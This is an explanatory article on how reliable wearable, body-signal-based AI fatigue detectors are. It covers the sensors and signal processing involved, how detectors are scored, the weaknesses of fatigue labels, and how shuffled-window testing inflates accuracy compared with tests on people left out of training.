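# How reliable are AI fatigue detectors that use wearable body signals?

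## What is a wearable fatigue detector, and how does it work?

A wearable fatigue detector combines a sensor worn on the body with a computer model that uses the sensor's signal to estimate whether the wearer is fatigued. The sensor may be in a wristwatch, chest strap, headband, earpiece or shoe insole. Researchers have proposed such devices for pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons and construction workers, but driving is the most studied use. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* (Adão Martins, Annaheim and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 59 studies published between 2015 and 2020, 27 of which were about drowsy drivers.

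Older ways of tracking fatigue have drawbacks that make wearable sensors attractive. Questionnaires and reaction-time tests interrupt work. Biomathematical models, common in civil and military aviation, predict fatigue from hours of sleep and work, but they describe an average person and may be wrong about a particular worker. Cameras detect yawns and closing eyelids, which can appear too late for a useful warning. A wearable records the individual continuously, but Adão Martins and colleagues point out that emotions, illness and the surroundings alter the same body signals.

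### Kinds of fatigue

Fatigue, broadly defined, is a reduced capacity to keep up performance after exertion, long work or long wakefulness. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, uses a similarly broad definition. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review of the risks to pilots, observes that this definition does not separate mental fatigue from sleepiness, although the two have different causes. The distinction matters when building a detector because the body behaves differently in each case.

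Physical fatigue is a decline in physical performance after exertion. It may affect the whole body or a single overworked muscle. A fatigued worker lifts and steps with less control, which raises the risk of injury. Physical fatigue also matters in some seated jobs. Helicopter pilots on sustained operations, for example, lose coordination in their hands and feet.

Mental fatigue is a decline in mental performance after long or heavy cognitive work, and it can affect even a well-rested person. Reactions slow and attention lapses, so an air traffic controller or a surgeon may miss something that would have been obvious two hours earlier.

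Sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep, and drowsiness is its more pronounced form. Lost sleep, long hours awake and the time of day cause it, and monotony makes it worse. It poses the most direct danger of any form of fatigue, because a driver who falls asleep stops steering and braking. Sleepiness and exhaustion often occur together, but a person can be exhausted after a day of carrying bricks without being sleepy. In *Development and validation of the tiredness identification index*, Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues (2026) used answers from 6,706 adults to build a questionnaire to distinguish the two.

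It is uncertain how many accidents fatigue causes. Police worldwide attribute 1–4% of road crashes to sleepiness and fatigue in their records, but questionnaires, in-depth investigations and observation of ordinary driving suggest 10–20%. The figures differ partly because officers cannot measure a driver's fatigue at the scene. Adão Martins and colleagues put fatigue's share of aviation mishaps at 4–8%.

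### The signals

The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions, adjusts the heartbeat through two branches. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart through the vagus nerve and can change the timing of the very next beat. The sympathetic branch speeds the heart up more gradually, and its effect lasts longer. Heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between successive beats, therefore reflects the activity of both branches, as Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues explain in *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (2026).

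An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Each beat produces a sharp spike called the R-peak, and the time from one R-peak to the next is the beat interval. Photoplethysmography (PPG), which most smartwatches use, shines light into the skin and times the pulses of blood. Measurements from good chest straps closely match those from a clinical ECG. Wrist devices are acceptably accurate at rest but less accurate during movement, and their manufacturers process the signal in different ways that they don't disclose.

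The effect of fatigue on heart rate depends on the kind of fatigue. Drowsiness generally lowers it. In *Exploring Neuro-Physiological Correlates of Drivers' Mental Fatigue Caused by Sleep Deprivation*, all eleven drivers had a lower heart rate when sleep-deprived than when rested. The mean fell from 69.9 to 61.8 beats per minute, and individual falls ranged from under 2 beats to more than 20. Demanding mental work raises heart rate slightly. Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, pooled experiments in which healthy volunteers performed a taxing cognitive task or an easier control activity. Heart rate was higher after the taxing task by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by statistical convention. Physical work raises heart rate far more, whether or not the worker is tired yet.

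HRV is also hard to interpret. In the same pooled experiments, overall variability fell slightly while beat-to-beat variability rose slightly. Many studies of drivers use the ratio between slow fluctuations in heart rate (0.04–0.15 cycles per second) and fast ones linked to breathing (0.15–0.40 cycles per second). *Home-Based Dynamics of Sleepiness-Related Conditions Starting at Biological Evening and Later* lists driving studies in which this ratio fell with drowsiness and others in which it rose, possibly because some drivers were fighting sleep and others were giving in to it. Ghazzal and colleagues reject the older interpretation of the ratio as a balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity, because parasympathetic activity contributes to both the slow and fast fluctuations.

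Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp or near the ear to record the voltages that large groups of brain cells produce. Analysts sort the signal by frequency into bands: delta (up to about 4 cycles per second), theta (4–8), alpha (8–13), beta (13–30) and gamma (above 30). They usually expect the slower bands to gain power as alertness drops. In *Application of Filter Bank to Improve Fatigue Monitoring*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) associate alpha mainly with fatigue from monotonous tasks, and delta and theta with fatigue from tasks that demand close attention.

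EEG is the most direct signal of drowsiness, and many researchers treat it as the reference. It is still ambiguous, because theta power also rises when a person is thinking hard, according to *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a paper on measuring mental load. In the experiments on mental fatigue that Goodman and colleagues gathered, theta rose in some studies and stayed level in others, and most found no change in alpha. In-ear sensors and headbands with dry electrodes are more convenient than the gel and cap of a laboratory recording, but they pick up less. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani, 2026) cites a comparison in which scalp EEG classified drowsiness with 87–89% accuracy and in-ear EEG with 80–83%.

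Some wearables measure skin conductance by applying a small voltage between two electrodes and measuring the current. Sweat makes skin a better conductor, and sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands. Sympathetic activity declines as a person becomes drowsy, so conductance should fall. El Sahmarany and colleagues give 2–20 microsiemens as normal and less than 2 as drowsy, but such a clean boundary seems optimistic because humidity and temperature also affect the reading. Posada-Quintero, Bolkhovsky and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation in Young and Healthy Subjects Is More Sensitively Identified*, found that 24 hours without sleep showed up more clearly in the faster fluctuations of skin conductance than in its level. *Beyond the time-on-task* describes a driving experiment that discarded its wrist recordings because movement had spoiled so many of them. A preliminary analysis of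 the 17 usable recordings showed no significant effect of fatigue.

**The muscles.** Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical impulses that make muscle fibres contract. Chemical changes in a tiring muscle slow these impulses as they travel along the fibres, so each one takes longer to pass the electrode and the signal shifts towards lower frequencies. This lowers the median frequency, which divides the signal's power in half. *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists* adds that amplitude typically rises during a sustained contraction without movement. *A Comprehensive Survey of Driving Monitoring and Assistance Systems* reports that amplitude falls with fatigue, but it also reports the shift to lower frequencies, so the frequency shift is the safer sign. It indicates the state of one muscle and is of little use for predicting whether the person is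 about to fall asleep.

**Movement.** An inertial sensor contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A sensor strapped to the shin or thigh can measure stride timing and impact, and adding a second sensor across the joint gives joint angles. Pressure-sensitive insoles measure the load under each part of the foot. *Biomechanical Monitoring of Exercise Fatigue Using Wearable Devices* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that with exertion, the ankle consistently bends upwards less and pressure moves from the toes to the ball of the foot. Results for the knee conflict, with separate studies finding that its peak bend increases, decreases or stays the same. For drivers, detectors mostly track hand movement, and several groups have used a smartwatch to record how the wearer steers.

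### From signal to alarm

The processing is much the same whatever the sensor. For example, in a heartbeat study, *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026) kept twelve young adults awake for 30 hours in a laboratory and had them drive a simulator for half an hour every two hours. They used a model to distinguish the first drive, labelled "Rested", from the last, labelled "Tired".

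The team sampled the ECG 512 times per second, then filtered it to sharpen the R-peaks and weaken the rest of the trace. They cut each drive into five-minute windows, each of which a model classifies as a single example. A new window began every 30 seconds, giving 51 per drive. An algorithm located the R-peaks in each window and computed the intervals between beats. The team discarded intervals shorter than 500 milliseconds (ms) or longer than 1,500 ms, which correspond to heart rates above 120 or below 40 beats per minute. They also discarded intervals more than three standard deviations from the mean. Finally, they checked the detected peaks by eye, a step that a device on the road would have to do without.

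From the clean intervals the researchers computed features, meaning numbers that summarise a window. One of the most common is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences, which measures variation from one beat to the next. For N beat intervals RR₁ to RR_N, *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* gives the formula as:

RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRₖ − RRₖ₊₁)² / (N − 1) ]

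For four intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 ms, the successive changes are 20, −30 and 20 ms. Their squares are 400, 900 and 400, which add up to 1,700. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives about 24 ms.

A second common feature, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals, here about 13 ms. If the same four intervals came in rising order (790, 800, 810, 820), SDNN would still be about 13 ms, because order does not affect it, but RMSSD would drop to 10 ms. This is why RMSSD mainly reflects the fast-acting vagus nerve, while SDNN reflects variability from all sources.

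The example also shows why cleaning matters. Suppose the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals. The device then records 800, 1,610 and 810 ms, and RMSSD jumps from 24 to about 805. The 1,500 ms limit would catch this error but miss smaller timing errors, such as those from a loose watch. Ghazzal and colleagues note that smartwatches tend to match ECG readings more closely on SDNN than on RMSSD.

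Longer windows make heartbeat measurements more reliable but delay warnings. Five minutes of heartbeats give a reliable RMSSD, and one or two minutes may be enough at rest, but measuring slower fluctuations requires longer recordings. One minute after a driver becomes drowsy, a five-minute window still contains four minutes of heartbeats from when the driver was alert. EEG features, usually the power in each frequency band, can follow changes over seconds.

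A classifier then turns the features into an output, most often just "fatigued" or "alert". It learns from windows that researchers have already labelled with a fatigue state, based on a rating, a performance test or eye closure. Two kinds of classifier are especially common for hand-made features. A support vector machine treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the fatigued points and the alert ones. A random forest combines many decision trees by taking the average or majority of their outputs. Each tree is a series of threshold tests, such as whether RMSSD is below 25 ms, and is built from a different random sample of the training data. Support vector machines were the most common choice in the studies that Adão Martins and colleagues reviewed.

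Neural networks can work without hand-made features. A convolutional network slides short filters along the signal. Each filter responds to a particular local shape, which the network learns during training. A recurrent network processes the signal in time order and keeps a running summary of what came before, which suits fatigue because it builds up gradually. *Automated and Continuous Fatigue Monitoring in Construction Workers* describes a recurrent network that uses muscle and movement signals from the forearm. Some designs use convolutional layers to find the shapes, then recurrent layers to follow them over time.

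It is hard to tell from a typical study whether neural networks do better than random forests or support vector machines. Networks have far more adjustable parameters and so need more data, but the studies in the 2021 review had only 14 participants on average. Cutting recordings into windows produces more examples without adding any people. El Sahmarany and colleagues describe one group that converted the intervals between heartbeats into images for a convolutional network. The network beat conventional models by roughly 6–17% with a chest strap and 4–14% with a wristband, but its accuracy was only 70% and 64%, respectively, on six drivers. Hand-made features limit a model to patterns its designer thought of, but an engineer can check each feature against known physiology.

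The output for a single window is noisy, so many systems smooth it, for instance by averaging the last few scores or requiring several "fatigued" results in a row. More smoothing reduces false alarms but delays true ones. An EEG system in the review by El Sahmarany and colleagues turns on a warning light after 3 seconds of detected drowsiness and adds a buzzer after 5. Another, built into a helmet, sounds an alarm and slows the motor to a stop.

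### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 windows, of which 100 come from fatigued people and 900 from alert people.

| | Detector output "fatigued" | Detector output "alert" |
|---|---|---|
| Person fatigued (100) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| Person alert (900) | 90 false alarms | 810 correct |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the detector classifies correctly (here 890 of 1,000, or 89%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of fatigued windows that it classifies as fatigued (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of alert windows that it classifies as alert (810 of 900, or 90%). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity (85%).

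Accuracy alone can be misleading when fatigue is rare. A broken device that always outputs "alert" would have 90% accuracy on these windows, one percentage point higher than the working detector. Its recall would be zero and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

All of these figures depend on the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen fatigued window a higher score than a randomly chosen alert one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two fatigued windows score 0.9 and 0.6, and three alert windows score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the fatigued window scores higher in five of the six possible fatigued-alert pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but someone still has to choose it before the device can sound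 an alarm.

These scores also depend on which windows the researchers hold back for testing. In a random-window split, they shuffle all the windows and set some aside, so the same person appears in both the training and the test data. If the windows overlap, the two sets can even contain parts of the same recording. In the study by Duverger and colleagues, neighbouring windows share 270 of their 300 seconds. Duverger's team avoided this with a leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test. They trained the model on eleven participants, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. A variant that needs fewer training runs leaves out several people at a time. Puspasari, Rus and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting driver fatigue using HRV measures and machine learning*, divided 40 drivers into five groups in this way and kept all of a driver's recordings in the same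 group. Both methods simulate someone using a device for the first time, when it has no earlier data from that person.

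## How do researchers decide who is fatigued?

No instrument measures fatigue directly, so researchers ask people how they feel, time their reactions or watch their eyes. Each method captures only one consequence of fatigue. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) concludes that no single method adequately measures even sleepiness alone. Researchers use these imperfect measures to label who is fatigued, then test detectors against the labels. An accuracy of 90% therefore means that a detector matches the labels 90% of the time, not that it identifies fatigue itself that often.

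### Ratings, reaction tests and eye closure

Many fatigue labels are self-ratings. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate their sleepiness over the previous ten minutes from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy, fighting sleep). A 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* treats ratings of 7 or more as unsafe for operational work. The Stanford Sleepiness Scale has seven levels, from alert and active to almost asleep. Aviation researchers often use the Samn-Perelli scale, which *Fatigue during Long-Haul Flights of Different Crew Compositions* describes as 1 (fully alert) to 7 (completely exhausted and unable to function effectively).

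For physical work, researchers often use the Borg scale of perceived exertion. Its original version runs from 6 to 20, so that ten times the rating roughly matches a healthy young adult's heart rate. The scale measures how hard the work feels at that moment, not how worn out the worker is, so a fresh runner can rate a sprint at 19.

The psychomotor vigilance test uses reaction time rather than opinion to measure fatigue. *No Effect of Chronotype on Sleepiness, Alertness, and Sustained Attention* describes a ten-minute version in which a signal appears on a small display at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible. Any response slower than 500 milliseconds (ms) counts as a lapse. Some driving simulators include a similar test, in which the car drifts out of its lane at random moments and the computer times how long the driver takes to start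 steering back.

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a person's eyes are more than 80% closed. A camera or a pair of sensor glasses can measure it without interrupting the task, but researchers define it differently. Abe lists studies that count the eye as closed when it is less than 20%, 25% or 30% open, and only some of them exclude fast blinks. *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys* also counts yawns towards the figure. Devices can also give different results for the same person. In one experiment that Abe reviews, 22 young adults took tests after a night without sleep. One device recorded more eye closure than after normal sleep, while another, which sampled the eyes only three times per second, recorded no change.

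### How well the measures agree

The Karolinska scale agrees moderately well with objective measures. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* cites a study in which 16 women rated themselves eight times a day for three days. Higher ratings correlated with slower reactions, more lapses and more alpha and theta power in the EEG. The correlation was 0.56, which means the ratings account for about 31% of the variation in the other measures.

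*Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients* found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of only 0.10 between lapses and the Epworth score, which comes from a questionnaire about how readily a person dozes off in everyday situations. One would expect a weaker relationship because the Epworth score measures a general tendency rather than current sleepiness.

Some researchers label people as fatigued because they have lost sleep, without using ratings or tests. But people differ greatly in how they respond. *Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction* tested 43 young adults after restricted sleep. Sixteen had no lapses on a ten-minute test, while the worst performer had 21. Participants' Karolinska sleepiness ratings ranged from 3 to 9.

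In several of the laboratory experiments that Abe compares, PERCLOS tracked lapses better than EEG or heart rate variability did. Its results in driving studies are less consistent. A simulator study of 41 adults found no change in PERCLOS after they had lost two to four hours of sleep. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, both younger and older drivers rated themselves sleepier on the Karolinska scale after sleep deprivation, but PERCLOS rose only in the younger ones. The older drivers' steering still got worse. Abe suggests that they were inattentive rather than falling asleep, and eye closure would not reveal inattention.

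Agreement between two labels is also less reassuring when researchers used one to set the other. *Detection of Driver Drowsiness Using Wavelet Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* classed a minute of driving as drowsy when PERCLOS was 30–40%, a range the team chose because drivers in a pilot study gave high Karolinska ratings in that range. *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* averaged each driver's rating with those of two trained observers, because drivers often misjudged their own state. Averaging may reduce individual errors, but it also mixes how sleepy a driver feels with how sleepy they look.

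### One rating for many windows

Drivers in these experiments typically rate their own fatigue every 10 or 15 minutes, but a detector may classify a new window every few seconds, so researchers usually give every window in a session the same rating. Song, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection*, did this with air traffic control instructors and trainees, who rated their fatigue after each simulated scenario. Asking during the task would have interrupted it and might have changed the body signals. But if a participant started fresh and finished tired, the early windows are mislabeled.

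The team checked for this problem by keeping only the second half of each scenario, where a rating given at the end should fit better. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.7%. The early labels may have been sound, but the drop could also have come from halving the data. The researchers also split the windows at random between training and test sets. Every window in a scenario has the same label, so a model can score well by recognising which scenario a window came from, which is easier with more windows per scenario.

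When one rating is used to label many windows, a dataset also contains far fewer judgements than its size suggests. *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* (Pan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 157 one-minute windows labelled "fatigued" and 2,655 labelled "alert". Each participant contributed about 96 windows over ten scenarios, or nearly ten per scenario, so the 157 fatigued windows came from only about 16 ratings. A few participants who interpreted the scale differently could have changed much of the fatigued class.

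### Dropping the middle

Before training a model, researchers often delete the cases that are hardest to label. Pan and colleagues removed every window with a Samn-Perelli rating of 4 ("a little tired"), which was 18.5% of their data. Kralikova, Spanik and Babusiak (2026), in *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning*, removed the middle third of the Karolinska scale from their training data. *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a convention that removes only ratings of 7. The same Karolinska rating can therefore fall into different classes:

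| Source | Alert | Dropped | Sleepy or drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kralikova and colleagues | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* | 5 or less | Between 5 and 7 | 7 or more |
| *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* | 1–6 | 7 | 8–9 |

Studies that use objective labels can also discard borderline cases. *Multi-Timescale Drowsiness Characterization Based on a Video of a Driver's Face* labelled people as alert when their median reaction time was below 400 ms and drowsy when it was above 500 ms, and discarded the cases in between.

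There is a reasonable case for removing mid-scale ratings from the training data. Pan and colleagues argue that people use the middle of the scale least consistently, so removing it gives the model clearer examples to learn from. The trained model still produces a graded score, which could serve as an early warning. But this does not justify removing mid-scale ratings from the test data, because a device at work has to classify everyone, and many workers are probably near the middle. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* reports that 585 Brazilian aircrew averaged 3.5 on the Samn-Perelli scale and 4.4 on the Karolinska.

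Finer distinctions between levels of fatigue can lower a detector's accuracy. *Heart Rate Variability for Classification of Alert Versus Sleep Deprived Drivers* used recordings of 86 drivers on real roads and reached 85% accuracy with two classes, but only 64% with three. Part of this drop is expected, because random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally common classes instead of half the time with two. The size of the drop also depends on the strength of the signal. *Accurate detection of acute sleep deprivation using a metabolomic biomarker* used blood samples to distinguish rested people from those awake for more than 24 hours. When the researchers added samples taken after 18 to 22 hours awake, accuracy declined in steps, but in comparisons within participants it never fell below 90.4%.

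### Early means alert, late means fatigued

A third shortcut is to label the start of a session "alert" and the end "fatigued". This requires no questions or tests, but it assumes that everyone tires on the same schedule. *Beyond the time-on-task* examined this assumption with 14 professional drivers, who drove an easy route for 45 minutes in a simulator and again, months later, on closed or traffic-free roads. The researchers labelled the data once by elapsed time and once by an EEG index of drowsiness, which compares each driver's alpha activity with their level at rest with eyes closed.

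The EEG index tended to be lowest early in the drive and highest late, but the timing varied widely between drivers. The choice of label also changed the heart rate result. Heart rate was significantly higher in the periods the EEG index labelled as fatigued, but did not differ significantly between the beginning and end of the drive. This does not prove that the EEG labels were correct, because the sample was small, the heart rate result was only modestly significant (p = 0.031), and the index measures drowsiness indirectly.

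With clock-based labels, a model can also succeed by learning elapsed time. Electrode gel dries, skin warms under a strap, and heart rate may settle as the wearer gets used to the experiment. A model can use any of these changes to tell early windows from late ones, even in someone who is not fatigued. In longer experiments, the body clock is another confounder. When Duverger's team compared the first and last drives of a 30-hour vigil, the drives differed in time of day as well as in hours awake. A control session of the same length and at the same time of day, with rested participants, would help separate these effects.

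In an experiment by Kralikova and colleagues, all 20 participants rated themselves sleepier after an hour of monotonous simulated driving, and their average Stanford rating rose from 2.4 to 4.15. But the outputs of two heartbeat models, trained on other people's Karolinska ratings, did not differ significantly between the first and last ten minutes. A new model trained to tell those two periods apart might well have succeeded, but researchers couldn't tell from its score alone whether it had detected sleepiness or some other change over the hour, such as the electrode gel drying.

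### Sleepiness or mental fatigue?

Even an accurate sleepiness rating is a doubtful label for a detector of mental fatigue, because sleepiness and mental fatigue are different. A break may help a well-rested person whose attention is worn out, but it will not replace a lost night's sleep. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Fatigue and Sleep in Airline Cabin Crew* found a study that reported Karolinska sleepiness ratings as a measure of fatigue.

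Questionnaires may not cleanly separate fatigue from sleepiness. In *Beyond the time-on-task*, drivers rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale and completed the mental items of the Chalder Fatigue Scale. After the 45-minute drive, their median Karolinska rating had risen from 2 to 4, but the Chalder score showed no significant overall increase. The paper concludes that the drivers were fatigued rather than sleepy, because a Karolinska rating of 4 is below its threshold for sleepiness. This inference is odd, since only the sleepiness rating clearly rose. The researchers suggest that the Chalder scale suits long-lasting fatigue better than the effects of a short drive.

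This stems from a disagreement about what the label should represent. *Beyond the time-on-task* treats fatigue and drowsiness as neighbouring points on a scale from alertness to sleep. *Distinguishing sleepiness from mental fatigue in sustained monitoring tasks* (2026) treats them as separate states that can occur together. Its researchers recorded eye movements, EEG, ECG and video from 20 pilots during 90 minutes of continuous monitoring. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to turn facial and behavioural cues into continuous scores for sleepiness and mental fatigue. They then selected a small set of body signals for each state and combined the two into an overall assessment.

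The combined classifier reached 94.8% accuracy on 30-second windows. Separate scores are better than a single ambiguous label, but this accuracy does not show that the formulas separate the two states correctly. An experiment that changed one state at a time would provide stronger evidence. For example, it could compare sleep-deprived pilots on a short, easy task with rested pilots on a long, demanding one.

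### What wrong labels do to the score

Random labelling errors make a detector look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector will score 90%. A detector that is right 80% of the time will score 74%, because the detector and the label are both right in 72% of all cases and both wrong, and so still in agreement, in another 2%.

Systematic labeling errors can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a session has 100 windows and the driver becomes fatigued after the 70th. A researcher labels the first 50 "alert" and the last 50 "fatigued", so windows 51 to 70 have the wrong label. A perfect detector would score 80%. A clock that switches to "fatigued" halfway through would score 100%, although it would be wrong about the driver in those 20 windows.

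Wrong labels can therefore explain a mediocre score, but they make a near-perfect score suspicious. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and a model still matches 98% of all the labels, it must be reproducing most of the errors.

Researchers can address some problems with self-ratings by using objective performance tests. A reaction time does not depend on how a person interprets "a little tired", and lane-drift tests can provide a new measurement several times a minute. These tests remove much of the noise that comes from people judging their own fatigue and from applying one rating to a long session. They also measure something closer to the danger, since a driver who responds late may crash.

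But performance depends on more than fatigue. *Beyond the time-on-task* cites an experiment in which performance declined during a long task but recovered when the researchers raised the reward. So a tired person who makes an effort can pass as alert, while someone who is bored or distracted may look fatigued. A fixed limit such as 500 ms also doesn't account for each person's normal speed. The vigilance test provides little information about the hours between tests, and how quickly someone presses a button is a poor measure of a controller's judgement or a builder's muscle fatigue.

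Using accidents as labels has similar gaps. *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* labelled the 60 seconds before each simulated crash as dangerous and all other driving as normal. That rule counts an alert driver who crashes through carelessness as a positive case, and a drowsy driver as a negative one unless a crash follows within 60 seconds.

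## How much accuracy is lost on a new person?

Fatigue detectors are less accurate on new people than on people whose recordings helped train them. In five studies that reported both scores, the drop ranged from 12 percentage points to 37 or more. Part of the drop is a real loss of accuracy on new people. The rest appears because the test on people in the training data overstated accuracy by giving the model information it would not have in real use. Researchers call this data leakage, and in fatigue studies it often comes from how they divide windows of the recordings between the training and test data.

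### How shuffling windows inflates a score

The air traffic control study by Song and colleagues shows how easily this happens. The team cut eye-tracking and ECG recordings into 5-second windows, starting a new one every 2 seconds. The first covers seconds 0 to 5 and the next covers seconds 2 to 7, so neighbouring windows share 3 of their 5 seconds. Windows two steps apart still share 1 second.

The team then randomly assigned 80% of the windows to the training data and 20% to the test data, so almost no test window was entirely new to the model. Most test windows have one neighbour before them and one after. The chance that both are also in the test data is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 96% of test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training data. If we also count windows two steps away, 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% share some signal with a training window. The true figures are slightly lower,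 because the team discarded noisy windows and a recording's first and last windows have fewer neighbours.

Neighbouring windows also had the same label, so a model could memorise the training windows and give each test window the label of the training window it most resembled. The model would score well even if the signals contained no information about fatigue.

Windows that don't overlap solve only part of the problem, because neighbouring windows still share slow drifts in the signal, such as those from drying electrode gel. After shuffling, the training data contain windows from every stage of the drift, so the model can learn which stage goes with which label, but the next driver's recording may drift differently.

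A model can also learn to recognise individuals. Suppose two people contribute 100 windows each, with 80 labelled fatigued for the first person and 20 for the second. A model could identify the first person by a low resting heart rate, then always output "fatigued" for that person and "alert" for the other. It would be right on 160 of the 200 windows (80% accuracy) without detecting any change in either person. A LOSO test removes this shortcut because the model has no earlier labels for the person being tested.

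### The driver-fatigue re-analysis

Kamrud, Borghetti and Schubert Kabban (2021), in *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning*, used a public EEG dataset to measure the effect of leakage. Twelve people had driven a simulator on a quiet highway. The researchers who collected the data labelled minutes 15 to 20 "normal". Each person then drove for another 40 to 100 minutes, until a questionnaire indicated fatigue, and the researchers labelled the last 5 minutes "fatigue".

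The original team cut these recordings into one-second windows, 300 per state for each driver, or 7,200 in all. They computed entropy features, which measure how irregular a signal is, and trained a small neural network on them. The training and test data both included windows from every driver, and the team reported 96.8% accuracy.

These windows did not overlap, but the design still made leakage likely. Each driver's "fatigue" windows came from one continuous five-minute block, and the "normal" windows came from another block at least half an hour earlier. A model could therefore label a second of EEG correctly by identifying which of the 24 blocks it came from.

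Kamrud and colleagues first tried to reproduce the published result with shuffled windows. They reached 83% accuracy, then 91% after trying different network sizes and training settings, which was still below the original result. Next, they made 12 test sets, each containing all of one driver's windows, and kept that driver's windows out of the training data. They used the same amount of training data as before and tuned the network again. Accuracy fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

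Even the 54% score may be too high, because the team chose the best network settings using the same held-out drivers on whom they reported it. The 95% confidence interval, 52.8% to 55.2%, is about as wide as 7,200 independent windows would produce, but the windows came from only 12 people. Another analysis in the paper, using the same features, gives 50%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector was better than guessing on a new driver. A version that used alpha and beta power instead of entropy scored 82% with shuffled windows and 50% on unseen drivers.

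The paper attributes the loss to covariate shift, which means that the inputs are distributed differently in the test data than in the training data, although the relationship between input and label stays the same. To illustrate this, the researchers reduced the alpha and beta features to two dimensions, divided the resulting map into 49 cells, and calculated the ratio p_test(x) / p_train(x) in each cell. The ratio is 1 where test windows are as common as training windows. With shuffled windows, it was close to 1 in about 14 cells. With one driver held out, it was close to 1 in only about 7, because that driver's windows clustered in a small part of the map.

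If differences between people are the problem, making their data more alike should help. The researchers tried this in two ways:

- They replaced each feature value with 1 if it was above that person's own median and 0 otherwise. The windows no longer clustered by person, but accuracy on unseen drivers stayed at 50%.
- They moved every person's fatigued windows towards one common centre and every person's alert windows towards another. Accuracy on unseen drivers rose from 50% to 80%.

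The first result is informative because half of each driver's windows were fatigued. If a feature rose with fatigue in everyone, most of its fatigued windows would have become 1s, and the model could have used that. Perhaps the features changed in different directions in different drivers, in which case the problem is not only covariate shift, because the relationship between signal and label also varies. But converting the features to ones and zeros may instead have discarded too much information, since the score with shuffled windows also fell, from 91% to 72%.

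The second result reflects another form of leakage. Moving a new driver's windows to the right centre requires knowing which windows were fatigued, which is what the device is supposed to predict. Kamrud and colleagues used these transformations only as a demonstration and advise against using them to improve a model. A fair test must therefore keep the people in the training and test data separate, but that alone does not make it fair.

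The same paper includes an extreme case of models recognising individuals, using EEG from 30 people, half of whom had schizophrenia. Each person's label never changed, so a model could infer the diagnosis by recognising the person. A neural network scored 99.2% with shuffled windows and no better than 50% on unseen people. Recognising individuals helps less in fatigue datasets because most people contribute both alert and fatigued windows. It still helps when some people are fatigued much more often than others.

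EEG researchers often tested models on people whose data they had also used in training. Kamrud and colleagues cite a 2019 review of deep-learning studies that identified 108 models intended to work across people. Researchers had tested only 23 (21%) on people whose data they had left out of training. The review is now seven years old and covered all uses of EEG, not just fatigue detection.

### The same detectors, tested both ways

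Heartbeat detectors also lose accuracy on new people. *Heart Rate Variability for Classification of Alert Versus Sleep Deprived Drivers*, the study of 86 drivers on real roads, also tested its model on drivers left out of training. Accuracy was 44%, compared with the earlier 85% for two classes and 64% for three. The researchers concluded that heart rate variability is a poor basis for detecting sleepiness in new drivers under realistic conditions.

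It is unclear whether the 44% accuracy is for two classes or three. Three seems more likely, because the study's abstract reports the figure right after the three-class result and adds that the "severely sleepy" class had the worst results. With two equally common classes, 44% would also be worse than guessing. If it is for three classes, the fair comparison is with the three-class result of 64%, and the loss is 20 points instead of 41.

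Coarse labels are unlikely to explain this loss. In *Detecting driver fatigue using heart rate variability* (Lu, Sjörs Dahlman and colleagues, 2022), drivers rated their sleepiness every five minutes, and the windows were also five minutes long. The data came from three experiments, two on motorways with 18 and 24 drivers and one on rural roads with 44. All of the participants drove both by day and at night.

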